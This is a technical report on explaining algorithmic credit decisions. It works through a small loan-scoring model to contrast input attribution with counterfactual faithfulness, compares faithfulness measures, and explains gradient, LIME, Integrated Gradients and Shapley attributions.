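# Counterfactual faithfulness and input attribution in explanations of algorithmic decisions

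## An automated decision and the two questions a person can ask about it

An explanation of an algorithmic decision describes how a computer model used information about a person, called its inputs, to reach a result. Much of the research concerns two kinds of explanation. Input attribution divides the model's output among its inputs. It might show a refused borrower that late payments counted more than the size of the loan. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. People often read an attribution as advice about what to change, but an attribution can be correct by its own definition without being counterfactually faithful. An explanation is counterfactually faithful if what it implies about changed inputs matches what the model does with them.

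Consumer credit is a good first example because lenders have for more than sixty years used formulas to decide on applications, and US law entitles rejected applicants to the reasons.

### From a record to a decision

Credit scoring first appeared in the late 1950s, in the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The alternative was for a loan officer to judge each application, often against a series of separate requirements. An applicant with too much debt for their income could be rejected even if the rest of the application was strong. A scoring model lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, and it gives identical applications the same score.

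Much of this now happens without anyone at the lender reading the file. Upstart, a US lending marketplace, said that 91% of the loans it enabled in the third quarter of 2025 needed no human intervention from the company (PYMNTS, *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*). The mortgage lender Better gives its median decision time as two minutes and 24 seconds (WTOP, *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem*, 2026). But a mortgage executive at Univest, a regional bank, told WTOP that the bank uses AI to summarise complicated tax returns and leaves the decision to a person.

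The model takes its inputs from the applicant's record, and each input is a factor (computer scientists say "feature" and the credit industry says "characteristic"). A credit record could yield hundreds of factors, but the Federal Reserve found that a typical scoring model uses only eight to fifteen. One common factor is credit utilisation, which is the balance a person owes on a card or account divided by its credit limit. The model builder might divide utilisation into ranges, such as below 50%, 50% to 90% and above 90%, and give each range a number of points. The person's score is the sum of their points across all factors.

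The builder fits the points to a large sample of past borrowers' accounts, some of which ended in default, so that the total tracks the log-odds of default. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that a borrower defaults to the chance that they do not. Scores that lenders buy, such as the FICO score (300 to 850), rise as risk falls, but a bank's internal scale may rise with risk. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, uses the predicted probability of default, so a high number counts against the applicant.

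In some real models, the effect of one factor depends on the value of another, so simple addition does not describe them. Statisticians call this an interaction, and interactions cause a good share of the trouble with explanations. Builders often divide borrowers into groups and fit a separate scorecard to each, so the same factor can earn different points depending on what else is in the record. Machine-learning models can pick up interactions without anyone specifying them, and Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, added such models to its underwriting software in January 2026.

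A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a cutoff, the value at which the decision changes. In the rule Nair and colleagues give, the lender accepts an application if the predicted probability of default is at or below the cutoff and declines it if the probability is above. Each lender picks a cutoff to suit its business, so two lenders with the same model can treat the same person differently. Cutoffs can also change over time. Until November 2025, Fannie Mae's software required a minimum credit score from an outside company before it would assess a borrower at all. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* announced that the company's own risk assessment would set the minimum from then on. A borrower whose outside score was too low in October could have passed in December with an unchanged record.

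Lenders may also add steps between the prediction and the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes a lender that estimates its profit from the probability of default and the interest rate, and so lends to a fairly risky applicant at a high rate. Refusing someone credit is therefore different from predicting that they will default, and an explanation of the prediction may leave out part of what produced the refusal.

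### A small loan model

A model with four factors can show most of the difficulties and is simple enough to check by hand. The running example below comes from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). The paper's version produces only a score, and this report adds the cutoff.

Each factor is a problem that the applicant's record either shows or does not show. Delinquency, a history of late payment, adds 3 risk points. Recent inquiries, which are requests from lenders to see the applicant's credit record and tend to accumulate when someone is seeking a lot of credit, add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation add 4 points if the record shows both, and nothing if it shows only one of them. In symbols, with each letter equal to 1 if the problem is present and 0 if it is absent:

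score = 3 × D + 2.5 × I + 4 × H × U

D stands for delinquency, I for inquiries, H for the short history and U for high utilisation. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. Shanklin and colleagues measure the points in log-odds, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the unit. The factors are realistic enough, since payment history, indebtedness, length of credit history and the search for new credit are four of the five groups of characteristics behind a FICO score. The interaction is also plausible, because a lender might worry more about a nearly exhausted credit limit when the applicant has no long record of repayment.

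The applicant has all four problems, scores 3 + 2.5 + 4 = 9.5 and gets a refusal.

Explaining that refusal requires comparing the applicant with something, because utilisation is only "high" relative to some other level. The record or population used for comparison is the reference, which many papers call the baseline. In the loan model the reference is an applicant with none of the four problems and a score of 0, but a lender could choose a different one. Nair and colleagues list several possibilities, all on the approved side: a record with near-ideal values, a record with median values, the approved record closest to the refused one, or the closest record that differs only in things the applicant can readily change.

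Closeness here means distance from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision switches from one outcome to the other. In a model with continuous factors, one can picture the boundary as a line or surface with refusals on one side and approvals on the other. The loan model has only 16 possible records, so one can list them. Without the 4-point pair of short history and high utilisation, the worst possible score is 5.5, which is an approval. With the pair, a record is approved only if it has neither delinquency nor inquiries. The lender therefore refuses three of the 16 records, those with the pair and at least one of the other two problems.

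### Explaining one decision

The formula and the cutoff describe the whole model, and for a model this small, that description is almost an explanation. In general, though, describing a model is different from explaining one of its decisions. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) compare a general description to explaining how to bake a cake: it lays out the rules without reference to any particular case. Someone who asks about a decision usually wants the reasons for that one outcome. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that even when people can understand a model as a whole, its individual decisions may still be hard to explain.

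The terms in this area are easy to confuse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, reserves "interpretability" for a property of the model, namely how far a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. "Explanation" is the broad category that includes counterfactuals, rules and examples. "Attribution" is the narrow problem of splitting one prediction into contributions from each factor. Researchers call an explanation "local" when it concerns one person's result and "post hoc" when someone computes it from a finished model.

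Explaining a decision afterwards has one large advantage when a model made it, because the model can be run again on an altered record as often as anyone likes, and each result is a fact about how it behaves. A loan officer cannot decide the same case again as though for the first time, and people are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built their proposal in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* on this ability to rerun a model. A bank could tell people what would have changed its decision without disclosing, or even understanding, the inner workings of its model.

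The task is hard because there are so many possible records. Four yes-or-no factors give 16 and fifteen give 32,768, and factors such as income, which can take thousands of values, add many more. Nobody wants an explanation that lists every record, so it has to be a summary, and what belongs in the summary depends on the question.

### Which factors mattered, and what would have changed the result

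Doshi-Velez and colleagues examined what people and courts want when they demand reasons from a human decision-maker, and much of the later work is organised around two of the questions they identified. The first is what the main factors in the decision were. The answer is a list, ideally in order of importance, which helps to check that the decision-maker considered the factors it should have, such as a child's interests in a custody case, and ignored those it should have ignored, such as race in a criminal prosecution. The second is whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. This question is useful when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses, because its presence on the list then does little to show whether it was used properly.

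Attribution methods address the question about main factors. The question about change calls for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a borrower who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They require every other variable to stay the same. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) observes that most researchers narrow the definition further, to the closest alternative input that gives a different outcome.

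One can answer the question about change in the loan model by testing one factor at a time. "Correcting" a factor means replacing its value in the record with the reference applicant's, leaving the other three factors unchanged, and running the model again.

| Record given to the model | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's actual record | 9.5 | Refusal |
| Delinquency corrected | 6.5 | Refusal |
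| Inquiries corrected | 7.0 | Refusal |
| Short history corrected | 5.5 | Approval |
| Utilisation corrected | 5.5 | Approval |

Delinquency adds more points than any other factor can add by itself, but clearing it from the record would not change the lender's refusal. High utilisation adds nothing by itself, but correcting it removes all 4 points that the pair adds and turns the refusal into an approval.

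Delinquency did matter, because it added 3 points to the score, and a fair account of how the applicant reached 9.5 has to include them. It is harder to say how much of the score is due to utilisation, because the 4 points belong to two factors jointly and the table gives no rule for dividing them. Both are questions of attribution. But a refused applicant who is told only that delinquency was an important factor will reasonably deal with the delinquency, and will then be refused again.

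Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a more ordinary example of the same gap. A system denies credit, and the two factors with the largest weights are annual income and loan amount. The applicant still cannot tell whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether changing both would still not be enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not blame the methods, whose designers never meant them to explain decisions. Even so, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) found that people commonly use attributions to answer questions about what a change to the input would do.

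### Facts about the model and facts about the world

The table records what a formula does with a file, which is not evidence of why people default on loans. Anyone with access to the model can alter a record to confirm that the model penalises high utilisation, but confirming that high utilisation causes default would take a study of borrowers. The Federal Reserve notes that high utilisation may reflect a setback such as a loss of income. In that case, the lost income both drives up the card balance and leads to the missed payments, so a lender can use utilisation to predict default well even though it isn't the cause.

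Suppose the applicant has lost a job and pays down the card with an unrecorded loan from a relative. The score drops from 9.5 to 5.5 and the lender approves the application. But the applicant is still out of work, and the real chance of repayment may hardly have changed.

Wachter and colleagues accept this limit. Their counterfactuals describe what a decision-maker believes, which "need not reflect reality", and they give the example of someone who thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, even though the belief is silly. This is the right kind of fact for a refused applicant, because the lender's model produced the refusal, whether or not the model is sound.

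*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the loan applicant with a biologist who trains a model to find out which genes govern the response to a cancer drug. The biologist wants to learn about the disease and has little interest in that particular model, since many others might fit the data equally well. In another example, Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Body mass index correlates with the factors they kept, so it carries information about who dies, but changing it in someone's record cannot alter the prediction because it isn't an input to the model. Whether it is important therefore depends on whether the question is about the model or about mortality.

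The explanations discussed here are about the model. Treating them as statements about the world requires extra assumptions about how the data arose. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* criticizes authors for rarely stating those assumptions and adds that the data satisfy them even less often.

It can also be hard for a person to turn a fact about the model into an action. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), point out that such advice is useful only if a changed value in the record corresponds clearly to an action the person can take. "Utilisation corrected" is one row of the table, but the applicant could achieve it by repaying the debt, persuading the card company to raise the limit, or having an out-of-date balance put right. The model gives 5.5 in every case. It also gives 5.5 for a longer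 credit history, which the applicant can get only by waiting.

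## When an explanation is faithful: testing what it implies about changed inputs

One person might attribute the loan refusal to the applicant's late payments and recent inquiries, while another might attribute it to their short credit history and high utilisation. Both explanations sound reasonable, so we can't tell from plausibility alone which better describes the lender's model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that are often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves on the input being explained. Their wording for faithfulness is stricter and refers to the model's "reasoning process". They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant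 will reoffend, together with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but gives the wrong grounds for the prediction may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its faithfulness would not need the explanation. Measuring how well people perform with explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

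In real systems, too, an explanation method can do better on one of the two qualities and worse on the other. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled a set of language tasks in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. On movie reviews, it compared attention weights with LIME. Attention weights are numbers inside a neural network that set how much it draws on each word, while LIME fits a simple model to the outputs on altered copies of the text. Attention weights matched the human markings better, with a score of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But deleting the words LIME ranked highest reduced the model's confidence more, by an average of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention weights.

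Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out, so some input will expose a mismatch, and researchers who try to show that a method is unfaithful can expect to succeed. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. In the loan model, "correcting utilisation lowers the score by 4" is a good explanation for this applicant, even though it is not true of every record with high utilisation. It is true of the four that also show a short history, but in the other four the correction changes nothing.

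### From an explanation to a test

A test of counterfactual faithfulness has four steps. Suppose the explanation is "the refusal was due to high utilisation".

1. Read off what the explanation implies about changed inputs. Here it implies that the lender would have approved the same record with lower utilisation.
2. Choose the changed inputs that bear on this claim, in this case the applicant's record with utilisation at the reference value.
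3. Run the model on them. The lender approves the changed record.
4. Score the agreement between the implied results and the actual ones. They match.

"The refusal was due to delinquency" fails the same test, because the lender still refuses the record when delinquency is removed. But the sentence could also mean only that delinquency raised the score. On that weaker reading it passes, because removing delinquency lowers the score by 3 points. Much of the disagreement about how to measure faithfulness starts at step 1.

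The results in step 3 have to come from the model itself, or the test could never contradict the explanation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar demand of methods that put a language model's internal states into words. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system that follows the four steps before showing the user an explanation. A language model drafts an explanation of what another model did, in this case a program trained to play the survival game Crafter. The system splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones. For example, if the draft attributes making a stone pickaxe to a plan to gather iron, the system can remove everything related to iron from the game state and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails and the system removes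 or rewrites it.

To evaluate the finished explanations, Kim and colleagues had another language model read each one and write five predictions about what the player would do in edited game states. They then ran the player on those states. Across 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the strongest competing system. Without the checking step, the same system scored 17%, although its explanations were equally informative and slightly more fluent.

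The 46% is not the share of true statements in an explanation. Each explanation is tested on the predictions it implies, so one that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish precision, whether the implied predictions hold, from generality, how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. An applicant told only that "delinquency raised your score" has received a precise explanation with very little generality.

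All of this concerns behaviour, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about reasoning. They found that much of the literature assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, comparing models' predictions would show whether they reason alike. But the assumption is easy to doubt, because a lender could replace the loan formula with a printed table of the 16 possible records and their scores. Every applicant would get the same result, and no test that only changes inputs could distinguish the table from the formula. The difference hardly matters, though, to someone who wants to know what would have changed the decision.

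### What a measure has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues propose that a measure of faithfulness has three components. The comparisons are the changed inputs and the weight each receives. The assessment is a rule for what counts as a good result on one comparison. The aggregation combines the assessments into a single number, usually by averaging. They rewrote eight published measures in this form, and three of them are enough to show how much these choices matter.

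Two of the three come from DeYoung and colleagues and apply to an explanation that names a set of factors, R. Write s(x) for the score of the original record x:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the factors in R removed)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the factors in R kept)

DeYoung and colleagues worked with text. Their score is the probability the model gives to its original answer, and they remove a factor by deleting a word. In a credit record, one would instead set the factor to its reference value. High comprehensiveness is good because it shows that the score depended on the named factors. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it shows that the named factors nearly reproduce the score by themselves. To test an attribution this way, one must also choose how many of its highest-ranked factors to include. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the passages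 that people had marked, and also averaged over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, tests the numbers in an attribution directly. If φ is the list of attributions and I is the list of amounts by which the factors change, then

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

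The product φ · I multiplies each attribution by the change in its factor and adds up the results, which gives the predicted drop in the score. The term in round brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is therefore the average squared error of the prediction, and lower is better.

The evaluator chooses which changes to average over, and in the loan model this choice can reverse which of two attributions scores better. With the factors in the order delinquency, inquiries, short history and utilisation, the attribution (3, 2.5, 4, 4) gives each factor the full drop from correcting it alone, while (3, 2.5, 2, 2) splits the 4 joint points equally between short history and utilisation. If the evaluator corrects one factor at a time, (3, 2.5, 4, 4) predicts every drop exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while (3, 2.5, 2, 2) is wrong by 2 points on two of the four comparisons and has an infidelity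 of 2. If the evaluator instead corrects all four factors at once, the score falls by 9.5. In that case (3, 2.5, 2, 2) is exactly right, while (3, 2.5, 4, 4) predicts a drop of 13.5 and has an infidelity of 16.

Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the evaluator makes very small changes to one factor at a time, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each factor. If the evaluator removes one factor at a time, it is the drop in the score that each removal causes. If the evaluator removes random groups of factors with a certain weighting, it is the Shapley value, a factor's average effect over all orders in which factors can be switched from the reference to the person's values. So a method can have the lowest infidelity because the evaluator chose changes that suit it.

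Different measures can also rank the same attributions in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four yes-or-no factors in which the full record scores 20. Removing only the first factor lowers the score by 12, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. They then compared three attributions, using each one's two highest-ranked factors to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

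| Attribution | Two highest factors | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best on one measure. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) predicts every single-factor removal perfectly but is the worst on the other two measures, because the first factor matters a great deal when all the others are present and very little when only the second is. Those two factors alone score 1 out of 20. The model is not pathological, since adding a factor never lowers its score, as one would expect when a lender's model scores problems in a record.

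### Two explanations of the loan refusal

The same conflict decides between the two accounts of the applicant's refusal.

| Test | Delinquency and inquiries | Short history and high utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct both factors together: fall in score | 5.5 | 4 |
| Correct one factor at a time: average fall in score | 2.75 | 4 |
| Keep only these two factors: score | 5.5 | 4 |

The comprehensiveness test corrects both named factors together, and it ranks delinquency and inquiries higher, by 5.5 to 4. Correcting the factors one at a time ranks short history and high utilisation higher, because either correction removes their whole joint effect. The rankings differ because the joint test measures how much of the score the named factors account for as a group, while the one-at-a-time test measures how much the applicant would gain by correcting a single entry.

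The last row is the sufficiency test, since a higher remaining score means a smaller loss. It must agree with comprehensiveness here because the two explanations divide all four factors between them, so keeping one pair is the same as removing the other. The two tests can rank two explanations differently only when the explanations overlap or leave some factors out.

The measures draw on an older distinction between what is necessary for a result and what is sufficient for it. A factor is necessary for the refusal if correcting it produces an approval. The short history and the high utilisation are each necessary, but the delinquency and the inquiries are not. A set of factors is sufficient if it produces a refusal even when all the other factors are at their reference values. The lender refuses only records that show a short history, high utilisation and at least one other problem, so neither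 pair is sufficient, and no explanation that names only two factors can be sufficient for this refusal.

An explanation that names only the necessary factors can omit the ones responsible for a decision. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two problems is present. An applicant with both could correct one and still receive the penalty because of the other. Neither problem is therefore necessary, and a test that corrects one factor at a time attributes the penalty to neither, although together they are entirely responsible for it.

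### Records unlike any the model has seen

Both tests require the evaluator to feed altered records into the model, some of which could not belong to anyone. Replacing the length of a 20-year-old's credit history with a reference value of 15 years produces a record of someone who started borrowing at five. A simple points formula can score that record without trouble, but a machine-learning model fitted to real borrowers had nothing like it in its training data, so its output may be close to arbitrary.

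Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in image recognition. Their network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary test images to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the altered images, since the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify them.

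Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy. The evaluator removes the pixels that an attribution method rates highest from all the training and test images, trains new networks from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls. If the method found the important pixels, accuracy should fall a long way. Three common methods did no better than choosing pixels at random or using a filter that outlines the edges in an image and has no access to the network. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better. On a small artificial dataset where only four of 16 factors carried information, they also tested a ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until the informative factors began to be removed.

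Retraining has a drawback when the aim is to explain an individual decision, because the model being tested is no longer the one that made the decision. A refused applicant has little use for facts about a model the lender never used. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that the original test is less ambiguous than Hooker and colleagues suggest. If replacing a factor changes a particular trained model's output, the replacement caused the change, however odd the input.

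Hase and colleagues still object to odd inputs, but for a different reason. They imagine a language model that has learned to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a result, someone replaces the word with a blank placeholder and sees how the output changes. The placeholder never appeared in the training data for the task, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random numbers at the start of training and on the designer's settings. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but explanations made this way also depend partly on those random numbers and settings.

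Their solution is to show the model incomplete inputs during training, so that they are no longer strange. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets, but accuracy on incomplete inputs rose by up to 22.9 points. Many explanations also scored worse. Comprehensiveness fell by as much as 24 points, which suggests that some of the earlier high scores came from odd inputs that pushed the model's confidence to an extreme. This approach is available to a lender who is building a model, but not to an auditor who receives a finished one.

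Retraining can also give better scores to attributions that are no more faithful to the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested the effect of blurring attributions, which uses no information about the model and so cannot make them more faithful to it. Blurring improved the retraining score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurred attributions remove solid patches of an image, which destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. On one dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained on images missing a random half of their pixels reached an accuracy of 71%, while those retrained on images missing a random rectangle of the same area reached only 28%. Credit records contain groups of closely related factors, such as several measures of late payment, and removing a whole group at once would probably have a similar effect.

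### Checking that the explanation depends on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more modest check. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, contain everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change a faithful explanation. They illustrate this with a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient changes whenever the weights do. For a neural network, they randomise either all the weights, in some runs layer by layer, or only those in a single layer, and then compare the explanations before and after. In a companion test, they train the model on data with shuffled labels.

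According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that two popular ways of highlighting the important parts of an image, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed because their results did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Both had done well on other measures.

In the loan model, the check would replace the weights of 3, 2.5 and 4 points with random values. An explanation that kept reporting the old contributions could not be describing the lender's model. But passing the check proves little, because an attribution with every sign reversed would also change with the weights, despite being wrong about every factor.

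*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of a sanity check depends on the images and the task, which means even a failure can mislead. Its tests used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, so a good explanation had to highlight that object and ignore the rest. Guided backpropagation passed these tests.

### Incomplete definition or unreliable measures

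So many conflicting results could suggest that the measures do not work, and Shanklin and colleagues cite researchers who have come close to saying so. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for image explanations and found that the measures did not capture the same thing.

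Shanklin and colleagues disagree with the diagnosis. All eight measures they examined judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so the conflict between measures doesn't come from rival ideas of what accuracy means. Each measure also defines its own quantity exactly, so they aren't measuring one agreed quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" is incomplete, because it requires an explanation to be accurate without settling what the explanation means. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that the refusal depended on those factors, that they were enough to produce it, or that they had the largest shares of the score. The right meaning has to depend on the explanation's purpose, and they try to work out which one suits US credit notices.

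Part of this argument is circular. Their framework admits only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs, so the measures inside it necessarily share that standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject the framework itself, which also excludes retraining. The loan model nevertheless supports their main point. Its formula is fully known and it has no random element, yet the tests still give conflicting results for the two explanations, so better measurement could not reconcile them.

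The placeholder and the blurred attributions show a different problem. An explanation is not, on any reading, a claim about the random numbers at the start of training or the shape of the hole that a removal leaves in an image. A measure that responds to such things is unreliable in the ordinary sense, and specifying its purpose more carefully will not fix it. One can look for this fault by repeating a test with something irrelevant changed, such as the random starting point, and checking whether the ranking of the explanations stays the same.

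If two remaining measures disagree, the choice between them depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant looking for an error in the file needs to know which single entry, if wrong, made the most difference. That favors correcting factors one at a time. An auditor who wants to know how much of the score the stated reasons account for should remove them together.

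## How attribution methods divide a score among factors

The applicant's 9.5 points are easy to divide among the four factors, except for the 4 points that short history and high utilisation add jointly. An attribution method needs a convention for dividing those, and four of the best-known methods don't all use the same one.

Two of the methods require factors that vary smoothly, so each letter in the formula 3 × D + 2.5 × I + 4 × H × U can take any value from 0 to 1. A U of 0.5, for instance, means utilisation halfway between the reference level and the applicant's.

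### The gradient

The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each factor, at the applicant's own record:

gradientᵢ = ∂s(x) / ∂xᵢ

Computing the gradient requires the record and a differentiable model, but no reference record. The gradient gives a rate for each factor, which is how fast the score changes when that factor changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the loan model, the rates are 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries, 4 × U for short history and 4 × H for utilisation. The applicant has H = U = 1, so the gradient is 3, 2.5, 4 and 4. At the reference record, the last two rates are 0. For example, a slight rise in utilisation does not change the score of someone with a long history.

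The gradient accurately describes how small changes to the applicant's current inputs would affect the score, but it poorly explains how the applicant came to score 9.5. Its four numbers add up to 13.5 rather than 9.5, and they depend on the units of measurement. If a lender records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the slope for income shrinks a thousandfold, even though every applicant gets the same score.

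The slope can also be zero for a factor that mattered a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If a penalty for missed payments works this way and a borrower has missed two, the slope at two is 0, so the gradient attributes none of the penalty to missed payments, even though they caused all of it. Models built from decision trees have this problem almost everywhere, because their scores change in jumps and are flat in between.

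### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method that uses no slopes and is designed to work on any model one can run, whatever its internal structure. LIME imitates the model near one record with a simple additive formula, in four steps.

1. Make altered copies of the record. Each copy keeps a random selection of the factors and switches the others off, which in text means deleting words and in a credit record could mean inserting reference values.
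2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the original record and σ is a width that the user chooses. Close copies count for more.
4. Find the additive formula, limited to a set number of factors, that has the smallest weighted squared error on the copies.

The coefficients of that formula are the attribution. The formula is the one that best mimics the model near this person, so the coefficients depend on how wide an area counts as near. In the loan model, fitting the formula to all 16 yes-or-no records, with d² equal to the number of factors changed, gives delinquency 3 and inquiries 2.5 at any width σ. Short history and utilisation each get 4 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which is about 2.9 when σ is 1. This value approaches 4, as in the gradient, when the width is very narrow, and 2 when it is very wide. Nothing in the lender's model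 determines which width is correct.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the record, there may be no faithful additive formula. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing that figure to the user. Their best example is a model whose flaw can be seen without an exact division of the score. It sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

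### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with flat spots differently, by measuring the slope all the way from the reference to the applicant. Their method, Integrated Gradients, takes the record x, a reference r and a model that one can differentiate. It moves every factor from r to x at the same steady pace, averages each factor's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the factor travelled:

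IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path completed. For the borrower with two missed payments, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole penalty.

In the loan model, H and U both equal α at every point along the path. Each one's slope is therefore 4α, which rises from 0 to 4 and averages 2. The other two slopes are constant, so the attributions are 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries, and 2 each for short history and utilisation.

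These attributions add up to 9.5, the difference between the person's score and the reference score. Integrated Gradients attributions always sum to this difference, a property called completeness. Users can therefore check the calculation by comparing the two. Computers approximate the integral by adding up slopes at a number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. In the loan model, 20 points, each at the end of its step, would give short history and utilisation 2.1 each. The total would be 9.7 instead of 9.5, so the user would know to add more points.

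Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two models with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. A lender that rewrites its software without changing anyone's score should not have to change its explanations. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement. Two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not, because they pass contributions backwards through a neural network layer by layer, so their results depend on how the designer arranged the layers.

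The user still has to choose the reference. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-black one because it shows no objects and the model's score for it is close to zero. A credit record has no obvious equivalent.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first used it to explain a model's predictions in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for computing Shapley values. It became popular through SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

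The factors replace the players, and the score replaces the earnings. The calculation starts from the reference record and switches the factors one at a time to the applicant's values, recording how much the score rises at each switch. A factor's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. Four factors have 24 orders. Utilisation adds 4 points in the 12 orders where it comes after short history and nothing in the other 12, so its Shapley value is 2. Short history also has a Shapley value of 2. Delinquency and inquiries add 3 and 2.5 points in every order.

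The usual formula groups the orders by which factors come first. Write n for the number of factors and v(S) for the score when only the factors in the set S have the applicant's values:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

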